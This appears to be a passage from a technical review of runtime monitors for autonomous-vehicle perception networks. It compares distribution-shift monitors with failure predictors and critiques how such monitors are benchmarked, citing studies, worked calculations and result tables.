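- People can label stored frames. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as common industry practice for retraining. The labels arrive days or weeks later, in time to show that a fleet has been getting worse since autumn but too late for a car that is in fog now. As with silent monitoring, the frames must include a random sample.
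- Another sensor can check the output. The survey describes one system that compares a segmenter's output with the geometry of lidar points, and another that uses a second camera to find objects the detector missed. These checks are fast, but they suit position and shape better than object class.
- Later frames can correct earlier ones. If the detector finds a pedestrian at 15 metres, it probably should have found the same person at 40 metres. This label arrives within seconds, but it never arrives for a pedestrian whom the detector misses throughout.

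The automatic labels are least reliable when the car needs them most, because fog also removes lidar returns and hides objects from both cameras. Risk tracking therefore suits slow changes across a fleet. A single car that has to react within seconds still needs either a shift score or a prediction of error in place of the labels.

### What a shift monitor can do without failure labels

Engineers can fit a shift monitor and set its threshold without any examples of failure. This is a real advantage only for failures in conditions that nobody has recorded, because failures in ordinary conditions are easy to collect. A detector that misses an object in 15% of frames, like the one in the TRIM study, produces thousands of examples from a medium-sized labelled dataset. Engineers still need some failures to find out whether the shift monitor's alarms are useful.

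A shift monitor can also respond to failures nobody has labelled, provided they come with a change in the whole image, such as a fogged lens or an unfamiliar kind of snow. A failure predictor learns only the mistakes that its labels define. If the dataset labels only vehicles and people, missing a deer or a fallen load counts as a success. A shift monitor doesn't need these labels, but a whole-frame score barely changes when one deer appears on an ordinary street.

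Even then, the shift has to make errors more likely, and several results suggest that it often does. In Keser and colleagues' filtering test, for example, segmenters did better on the Indian images that looked most like the training data. Shift can therefore be useful evidence of a higher error rate, but it isn't a reliable sign of an error in any given frame.

### Failure predictors under shift

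The strongest argument for shift monitoring is that a failure predictor is itself a learned model, trained on recorded conditions, and may stop working in the same fog that defeats the detector. A simple case shows why the two kinds of monitor differ here. Suppose a failure predictor computes the score w · v from a feature vector v, and a shift adds the same vector δ to every frame's features. The score changes by

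w · δ,

which can be positive, negative or zero. A large shift in the wrong direction therefore makes the predictor *more* certain that all is well. The average squared Mahalanobis distance rises by

δᵀS⁻¹δ,

which is never negative. A distance responds to unfamiliar features in every direction, whereas the predictor has learned only the directions that separated failures from successes in its training data. (Dimming, which can reduce the distance, is an exception.)

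The evidence on real networks is mixed. Keser and Knoll list distribution shift among the frequent causes of detection failures, but they trained and tested each predictor on the same dataset. In the most direct test, the earlier one by Rahman and colleagues, the failure predictor still worked when moved from KITTI to BDD100K but not when moved from BDD100K to KITTI. The results for the OpenVLA robot arm also varied with the type of shift. A failure predictor can survive a change of dataset, but an engineer cannot count on it, and the predictor's output does not show whether it still works.

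Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to work around this with an error predictor that only has to rank most high-error inputs above most low-error ones. They extend Podkopaev and Ramdas' method by replacing the missing labels with this second model's estimates of the first model's error. They use labelled data to choose a threshold that separates high errors from low ones, then track the share of new inputs whose estimated error exceeds it.

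In tests on tabular data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. The thresholds still caught 40% to 90% of the high-error cases, and fewer than 20% of the flags were wrong on the original data. After a shift, the share of wrong flags almost always stayed below 25% but sometimes reached 40%. These shifts were fairly mild. Amoukou and colleagues created them by restoring groups they had largely removed from the first model's training data. For numerical features, they had left a fifth of each group in place.

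Amoukou and colleagues' guarantee against false alarms assumes that inputs with a low error but a high estimated error do not become more common during operation. They found only small violations in their tests, and they argue that a large one would require a shift aimed specifically at those rare inputs. This argument is less convincing for a camera, because a light haze could raise the estimated error of every frame while the detector still performs well. That would break the assumption without singling out any frames. The assumption also covers only false alarms, so the monitor will still miss a new kind of error that the estimator fails to recognise.

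### Errors that change the driving decision

Both sides of the dispute aim to protect perception, but passengers and pedestrians are affected only by what the car does. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to determine when a perception error is dangerous. They cite work by Dreossi and colleagues in which an obstacle detector's mistakes threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles.

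The answer depends strongly on speed, as stopping distances show. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 83 metres from 100 km/h. If the detector misses a pedestrian 60 metres ahead for half a second, the slower car can still stop in time. The faster car was already too close to stop, and each additional tenth of a second of delay raises the collision speed.

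Engineers could build this into the labels by running the car's planner once on the detector's output and once on the correct objects, and marking a failure only if the planned braking or steering differs by more than a set amount. Most missed cars in side streets would then not count as failures. However, the labels would hold only for that planner, and there would be far fewer failures to learn from. SelfOracle is designed to predict actual crashes and departures from the road, but these depend on much besides the image, and most of its alarms were false.

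The response to an alarm can also be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control to a driver is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may not be safe on a motorway. A monitor that ignores the car's speed and surroundings therefore cannot distinguish alarms that will reduce the risk from those that will increase it.

This is a persuasive account of what ultimately matters, but it doesn't settle which signal to monitor, because a shift score, a failure predictor and a comparison with lidar could all be evidence that the car is about to make a bad decision.

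### Three monitors in series

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) give each aim its own monitor and test the design on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An ODD monitor first checks the aircraft's position and attitude. A shift monitor then checks four simple properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. If both accept the image, the detector runs, and an OMS monitor compares the activations behind each detected runway with boxes fitted to the activations from correct detections. Any of the three monitors can reject the image.

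They draw the line between shift and failure monitors by the signal each one reads. Only monitors that read the input or other sensor data count as shift monitors, and everything that reads activations or outputs counts as an OMS monitor. Their reason is that unusual activations may come from an unusual image or from the network's misreading of an ordinary one. By this definition, the Mahalanobis distance on a driving network's features is a failure monitor. The definition is tidy, but reading activations does not make a score follow errors, as the interval monitor's alarms on every KITTI image suggest. (Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet co-wrote this paper, the 2022 argument and the survey, so the three are not independent support for the same division.)

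Dario and colleagues report rejected images as shares of all images. An output counts as wrong if the detector misses the runway or draws a false one. Dividing the number of wrong outputs a monitor rejects by the total number of wrong outputs, and doing the same for correct outputs, shows how well the monitor tells them apart.

| Test images | Wrong outputs | Shift monitor rejects: wrong / correct | OMS monitor rejects: wrong / correct |
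|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Thickest fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Lightest Gaussian noise | 32% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Heaviest Gaussian noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

On unaltered images, the shift monitor rejects wrong and correct outputs at almost the same rate, so it is no better than random rejection at finding errors. The OMS monitor does better on these images. In the thickest fog, the detector is still right in 71% of images, but the shift monitor rejects nearly all of them, which illustrates Guérin and colleagues' objection.

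The noise results, however, favor monitoring for shift. Under the heaviest noise, the OMS monitor rejects only 6% of the wrong outputs but 46% of the correct ones. The shift monitor, fitted only to clean images, rejects all of these wrong outputs. The OMS monitor probably misses most of them because the detector often finds no runway in noisy images, which leaves the monitor with no activations to check. It is not a trained failure predictor, but its results show how a monitor that depends on the network's output can fail together with the network.

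In Dario and colleagues' tests on the unaltered images, all three monitors together reject 48% of the wrong outputs, but also 39% of the correct ones. Random rejection at the same overall rate would catch 41% of the errors, so the combination adds little. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, but monitors that reject different images will always catch more errors together than alone, even if each rejects at random. They also judge the loss of availability too high for a safety-critical system.

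### Letting the shift score set the context

When monitors run in series, their false alarms accumulate because any one of them can reject the frame. The car can instead use the shift score to adjust how it interprets the failure predictor. Suppose the perception model errs on 5% of frames in clear weather and 40% in fog, and in both conditions the predictor flags 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones. An alarm then indicates a real error about 17% of the time in clear weather and 73% of the time in fog.

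| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that are correct | 17% | 73% |
| Wrong outputs among frames without an alarm | 1.3% | 14% |

In fog, a frame that the predictor accepts is almost three times as likely to be wrong as an unmonitored frame in clear weather. The car should therefore drive more cautiously in fog even when the failure predictor raises no alarm. The calculation also assumes that the predictor's rates stay the same in fog, and a shift alarm signals that they may not.

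Shift alarms and failure alarms call for different responses. A shift usually lasts for minutes, so it can justify a lower speed, a longer following distance or a planned handover. A predicted failure concerns the current output, so the car can check that output against radar or lidar. A shift monitor would be more useful if it also identified the type of shift, which a failure predictor that outputs only "wrong" cannot do. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a backup sensor or noise removal can restore a degraded image, but repairing the image will not help a detector recognize a class it has never learned.

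## How shift monitors are tested

To test a shift monitor, a team has to decide which frames to treat as normal and which as shifted, what data it may use for tuning, and whether to count frames or drives. These decisions make up the *test protocol*, and each can change which monitor performs best. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, describes inconsistent evaluation as an obstacle to tracking progress in the field.

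### What counts as normal

OpenOOD v1.5 includes tests that combine semantic and covariate shift. Whoever designs such a test must decide whether a snowy picture of a known class counts as normal. A monitor that responds to snow loses points if the picture counts as normal and earns points otherwise.

Labelling a whole dataset as shifted can also mislabel individual images. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) consider a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include trucks. German traffic signs would normally count as shifted data for this network, but it may correctly classify a sign that shows a truck as "truck". They recommend leaving such cases out of the results.

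The choice of normal frames matters even when the shift is the same. Schmidt and colleagues fitted a density model to a segmenter's pooled activations on Cityscapes and added synthetic fog to two datasets, Cityscapes and Lost and Found. In the Lost and Found test, the normal frames were apparently that dataset's fog-free images.

| Fog density (per metre) | AUROC, Cityscapes | AUROC, Lost and Found |
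|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.678 | 0.605 |
| 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.703 |
| 0.02 | 0.985 | 0.882 |

The monitor's model of normal came from Cityscapes in both tests. Clear Lost and Found frames probably differ somewhat from that model, so the difference between clear and foggy frames is smaller. A monitor in a car is in the same situation as in the Lost and Found test, because it always scores streets that were not in its training data.

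### Kinds and severity of shift

A team can make the same monitor look poor or perfect by choosing which shifted datasets to test it on. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) tested the softmax-based detector ODIN on CIFAR-10 against 150 shifted datasets, and ODIN's AUROC ranged from about 0.57 to 1.

Severity has a similar effect. In the standard model of fog, the share of light that reaches the camera from a distance of d metres is

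t = e^(−βd),

where β is the fog density. At 50 metres, the three densities in the table let through 78%, 61% and 37% of the light. A paper that tested only the thickest fog would report a near-perfect monitor, and one that tested only the thinnest would report a weak one.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that failing to detect light fog is less serious because light fog also degrades segmentation less. Their transformer-based segmenter, P2F, scored an IoU of 75.8% in the lightest fog, 73.6% in the middle one and 68.5% in the thickest. The argument is reasonable, but the near-perfect correlation they report between detection and segmentation quality is based on only these three densities.

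They also tested white boxes that imitate dead pixels, using 20 sizes between 0.7% and 11.9% of the image. They left out smaller boxes because the monitor did not detect them reliably, and larger ones because it detected them all. Choosing severities from the monitor's results is acceptable for showing that its performance rises with severity, but not for comparing two monitors, because the range would favour the monitor used to choose it.

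Measuring the driving network's error at every severity gives a better basis for choosing when the alarm should sound. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, added a constant to every pixel value (on a 0 to 255 scale) in recorded simulator images, in 241 steps from −120 to +120. The network's steering barely followed the correct angle at +80 and had clearly stopped following it at +120. They put the safe limit for brightening between +40 and +80, so an alarm at +5 would be needlessly early and one at +100 would be too late.

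Their distance measure, the overlap between the colour histograms of two images, also shows why a fixed threshold is hard to set. Without any shift, the overlap was 0.83 and 0.80 in two example pairs of different road frames. Brightening by 40 reduced it to 0.63 in one pair and 0.37 in the other.

Another approach searches for the shifts that a given detector handles worst. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) tested ten strong image detectors this way, and all of them did markedly worse in more than one kind of search. Some accepted images as normal because of their colour. Such searches find weaknesses that a fixed set of test images can miss, but they don't show how often a car would encounter them.

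### The main driving datasets

Most tests on street images take their shifted frames from a few sources. The last column assumes that the normal frames come from Cityscapes, as they often do.

| Dataset | What varies | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real fog, night, rain and snow, each with a clear image of the same place | Different |
| Foggy Cityscapes | Density of synthetic fog | Same images, altered |
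| BRAVO | Lens flare, raindrops on the lens and inserted objects, plus real images from ACDC and elsewhere | Partly the same |
| Indian Driving Dataset | Country, roads, vehicles and signs | Different |
| BDD100K | Time of day, weather and type of road | Different |
| SHIFT | Simulated weather, time of day and traffic density, in steps or gradually | Simulated |

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) finds no benchmark dedicated to out-of-distribution detection on lidar data, so researchers mostly adapt KITTI, nuScenes and the CARLA simulator.

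### When a monitor recognises the camera

A monitor can score perfectly on ACDC without detecting any weather, because ACDC's images also differ from those of Cityscapes in camera optics, colour processing, size and compression. These differences affect every frame, as fog does.

Suppose a monitor's score has a standard deviation of 1 on normal frames. Fog raises it by 0.5, and a new camera raises it by 6. For Gaussian scores with equal spread, a rise of δ standard deviations gives an AUROC of

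Φ(δ / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. Fog alone gives 0.64, which is a weak monitor. Fog seen through the new camera gives a rise of 6.5 and an AUROC that rounds to 1.000, but clear weather seen through the same camera gives 1.000 too.

Schmidt and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their density model reached an AUROC of 0.999 on ACDC, 0.999 on A2D2 and 0.998 on the Indian images, all taken with other cameras. On Foggy Cityscapes, which keeps the Cityscapes camera, it reached 0.845 across all fog densities. The camera can't be the whole explanation, because the model also scored 0.991 on Rainy Cityscapes, which adds synthetic rain to Cityscapes images. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this score is slightly lower than those on ACDC, A2D2 and the Indian images because the camera is unchanged.

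Keser and colleagues' result is consistent with a camera effect. Their normal frames for ACDC may have been its own clear images, and their CLIP encoder missed 22% of the rain images. Schmidt and colleagues' monitor, which used Cityscapes as normal, missed only 0.3% of ACDC as a whole. The two monitors differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish a camera effect.

Lidar tests that combine datasets have the same problem, and it may be worse. Sensors differ in the number and spacing of their beams and in how they record the strength of a return, so the sensor can be identified from a scan even when the road is empty.

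### Controls for the camera

The easiest control is to score clear frames from the new camera, which requires no new data because ACDC already includes them. If a monitor fitted to Cityscapes separates ACDC's clear images from Cityscapes almost as well as it separates the foggy ones, its result is only weak evidence that it detects fog.

A stricter test uses the same pairs to check whether the bad-weather image of each place scores higher than the clear one. A monitor that responds only to the camera gets about half of the pairs right. To test the alarm as well as the ranking, a team has to fit the monitor to clear frames from ACDC's camera and set the threshold on other clear frames from that camera, using different routes for each step.

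Engineers can use normal data from several cameras to test whether a change of camera causes false alarms. With five cameras, they fit the monitor to clear frames from four and count its alarms on clear frames from the fifth, then repeat this for each camera. The average estimates the false-alarm rate after a camera replacement. Each camera should also supply some shifted frames, because if one camera recorded all the fog, the monitor could be responding to that camera instead of the fog. Training on several cameras also widens the range of activations that count as normal, which may hide weak shifts.

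A team can also withhold one condition from a single dataset. *DriveFlow* (2025) removes every rainy scene from the nuScenes training set, then tests an object detector on rainy scenes and on night scenes, which remain in the training set but are rare. It studies the detector's robustness, but the same split would also be a good test for a monitor, which should flag the rainy scenes and accept the night scenes. If the rainy scenes come from only a few streets, though, the monitor could be responding to the streets rather than the rain.

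Xu splits BDD100K into day and night, so the two sets don't also differ in which dataset they come from. His method reduces each image to a few numbers and measures the distance between the two sets' distributions. Detecting a difference between whole sets is much easier than judging a single frame. If night shifted the mean score by only 0.2 standard deviations, the difference between 1,000 day frames and 1,000 night frames would be about 4.5 standard errors, which is beyond reasonable doubt, but the AUROC for single frames would be only 0.56.

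Testers can create shifted frames by altering normal ones, which keeps the camera and the street the same. *The Constant Eye* (2026) uses an image generator, Flux, to restyle real frames from three front cameras in ten ways, including heavy snow, dusk, dust and motion blur. Its 69,120 images keep the layout of each scene almost unchanged. The benchmark tests driving models. A team using it to test monitors would also have to control for traces that the generator leaves, for example by generating an ordinary daylight version of each frame and counting it as normal.

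### Tuning on shifted data

Nearly every monitor has settings, such as the layer it reads, the number of neighbours or the threshold. *Tuning leakage* occurs when a team chooses these settings using the same shifted frames it later tests on, which makes the monitor look better than it is. Testing on different images from the same shifted collection helps only a little, because the settings are still tuned to the same kind of shift.

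Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a protocol with three datasets, called OD-test:

1. Fit the detector to a normal dataset.
2. Choose its threshold and other settings with the help of one shifted dataset.
3. Measure its accuracy on a shifted dataset that it has never seen, mixed with an equal number of normal images.
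4. Repeat this for all combinations and average the results.

A classifier trained to separate the first two datasets can do very well when tested on only those two, because it needs to learn only how they differ. Testing on the third dataset reveals this weakness. Across 308 combinations per method, Shafaei and colleagues found that the detectors of the time approached random guessing as the images became larger and more realistic. The protocol is still sound, although those detectors are now old.

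*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) showed that the AUROC of both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector depends on the tuning dataset, and that the best tuning dataset varies with the shift being tested. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that changing the tuning dataset could still reverse the ranking of leading detectors on OpenOOD.

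Leakage can also occur when a team selects a monitor by its test results. Suppose 95 monitors all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured AUROC will be about 0.85. The inflation is probably smaller for Keser and colleagues' 95 combinations of encoder and model, because scores on shared test images have correlated errors.

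Mondal and colleagues choose detector settings without shifted data by making a substitute from the training set. They remove a few classes at random, train a new copy of the network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as shifted. They repeat this with several random choices, then apply the settings that work best on average to the original network. For detectors with many settings, this method did better than tuning on noise images or adversarially altered ones, but all three approaches did about as well for detectors with few settings.

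The method requires training several networks for each number of removed classes tested, which takes a lot of compute for a driving network. Removing classes also makes little sense for street frames, since nearly all of them contain roads and cars. A team could remove conditions instead, for example by leaving rain out of the training data, tuning the monitor on rain, and then testing it on snow and fog.

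### The unified driving benchmark of 2026

A benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 tests nine detectors under one protocol on simulated and real driving images. The detectors belong to four families, based on reconstruction, density, distance and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones, and a detector can use either network to measure how normal a new image is.

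The benchmark generates its shifted frames automatically, using three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks. It measures the areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves, F1 scores at five thresholds and the time per image. Distance-based detectors performed best and most consistently across the datasets and shifts, and density-based detectors did almost as well. Reconstruction and GAN-based detectors were less consistent, especially under attacks and complex changes.

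This ranking fits what is known about the methods, since plain fog can lower a reconstruction error. Altering the images instead of taking them from another collection also keeps the camera the same. But the benchmark's abstract ranks the families without giving their scores, so it doesn't show how large the lead is or whether it would matter on the road.

An overall ranking of monitors also depends on the mix of shifts tested. Adversarial attacks, which are often too small to see, have little in common with fog. If every shift has equal weight, attacks make up four sevenths of the average, so a manufacturer concerned mainly with weather should look at the three weather results separately.

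Another problem with F1 is that it depends on the share of shifted frames in the test. A monitor that catches 95% of shifted frames with a 5% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.95 if half the frames are shifted, but 0.04 if one frame in 1,000 is.

To test attack detection on video, *AD²* (2026) records pairs of successive frames from three cameras in CARLA. Either frame can be clean or attacked, and the label depends only on the later one. Because some pairs go from attacked to clean, a detector cannot succeed just by flagging any change between frames.

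### What Monitizer automates

Monitizer is an open-source tool that tunes and compares monitors for a given network and its normal data. It comes with 19 monitors, nine datasets and 15 trained networks. The user can set a goal, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of normal ones. The tool then searches for the settings that best meet it, using random search, grid search or gradient descent.

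Monitizer tunes and tests on separate images, which avoids the crudest form of leakage. If the user tunes and tests on blur, though, the result applies only to a shift the user expected. The tool automatically generates shifts such as noise, blur, rotation and changed contrast, and reports results for each type separately instead of averaging them. The 70% in the example would be far too low for a car, because it allows false alarms on 30% of normal frames, or three false alarms a second at ten frames a second.

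Azeem and colleagues use a small network trained on handwritten digits to show why separate results matter. The table gives the AUROC for four of the monitors.

| Shift | GradNorm | Mahalanobis | Energy | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Higher contrast | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Inverted colours | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Rotation | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
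| Japanese characters | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

GradNorm is the best monitor on noise and among the worst on inverted images. Azeem and colleagues conclude that the monitors have barely any behaviour in common, but part of the disagreement looks like a software error. MaxLogit uses the largest raw class score, and Energy combines all the class scores in a way that the largest one dominates. The two should therefore rank images almost identically, but their AUROCs add up to exactly 1 in every row, as they would if one of them had the wrong sign. The reversal between GradNorm and the Mahalanobis distance is more convincing evidence of a real difference, because reversing GradNorm's sign would not make it good at both noise and inversion.

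For driving, Monitizer is a useful starting point rather than a complete test. Its only road data are cropped traffic signs, and its standard results are AUROC or the share of images classified correctly. It also calculates a confidence interval for that share,

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n),

which assumes n independent images. For a false-alarm rate of 5% on 1,000 images, the interval is ±1.4 percentage points. If the images are 50 near-identical frames from each of 20 drives, n is effectively 20 and the interval grows to ±9.6 points, which is wider than the rate itself.

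### From frames to drives

Counting frames can also make two different monitors look the same. Suppose a test has ten foggy drives of 600 frames each. One monitor misses a random 10% of the frames in every drive. Another catches every frame in nine drives and none in the tenth, so both have a miss rate of 10%. With a short window, the first monitor raises an alarm within about a second on every drive, while the second raises none on the tenth.

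Measuring the *detection delay* requires knowing when the shift begins. Simulated drives provide this, as does a real recording of a car entering a tunnel, but collections of separate images don't. Reports of the average delay should always include the number of missed shifts, because the average can improve when a monitor misses the gradual shifts that take longest to detect.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of what a monitor does for the whole system:

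- *Safety gain* is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- *Residual hazard* is how much less safe it is, with the monitor, than it would be with perfect perception.
- *Availability cost* is how much of its task the system fails to do because of the monitor.

For a given network, safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the total hazard that the network's errors cause, so a monitor can only change how that total is divided between the two.

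They tested this in CARLA with a car that uses a YOLO detector to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. The monitor stops the car if the image contrast drops too low or if a detected box appears implausibly. Over 53 runs with rain, smoke, sun flare and other disturbances, they computed the measures twice, once by frame and once by what happened to the car. This monitor doesn't read activations, but the measures would apply equally to one that does.

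| Unit | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors, by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor performs well on individual frames, flagging 76% of those with detection errors and wrongly flagging only 6.5% of all frames. On the road, however, it prevents about four out of eight accidents and reduces driving time by 80%.

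False alarms lose so much of a run partly because of the simulation's rules. The car stops instantly after an alarm and never starts again, so one false alarm at frame 44 of a 220-frame run loses 80% of that run. A car that slowed down and recovered would lose much less. The choice of unit would still matter, because a frame count gives every false alarm the same small weight, however long the interruption that follows.

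False alarms can also make a system less safe. In another of their tests, a drone has to choose an emergency landing site, and its monitor rejects sites that look dangerous. The monitor removes about 80% of the hazard when counted by site, but only a third when judged by where the drone finally lands, because rejecting a good site can leave the drone with no other safe one.

Published tests of monitors report different parts of what driving needs.

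| Test | False alarms | Delay or warning time | Errors or accidents avoided | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, street images | per frame | – | – | – |
| Cai and Koutsoukos, simulated braking | per episode | seconds | – | – |
| Luo and colleagues, aircraft taxiing | per trial | episodes | – | – |
| Stocco and colleagues, SelfOracle | per 3-second window | seconds before failure | failures predicted | – |
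| Hussain and colleagues, DeepGuard | – | – | failures prevented | – |
| Dario and colleagues, runway images | per image | – | wrong outputs rejected | correct outputs rejected |
| Guerin and colleagues, simulated pedestrian | per frame | – | accidents avoided | driving time lost |

No row has measurements from whole drives in all four columns, and none includes false alarms per hour. Xiong and colleagues measure false alarms over time, but for a collision predictor. The four measures also require different data. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires many hours of ordinary driving, measuring delay requires shifts with a known start, counting errors avoided requires labels, and measuring availability requires a car or simulator that responds to the alarm. A simulator such as CARLA can provide all of these, but only real drives can show whether its false-alarm rate is realistic.
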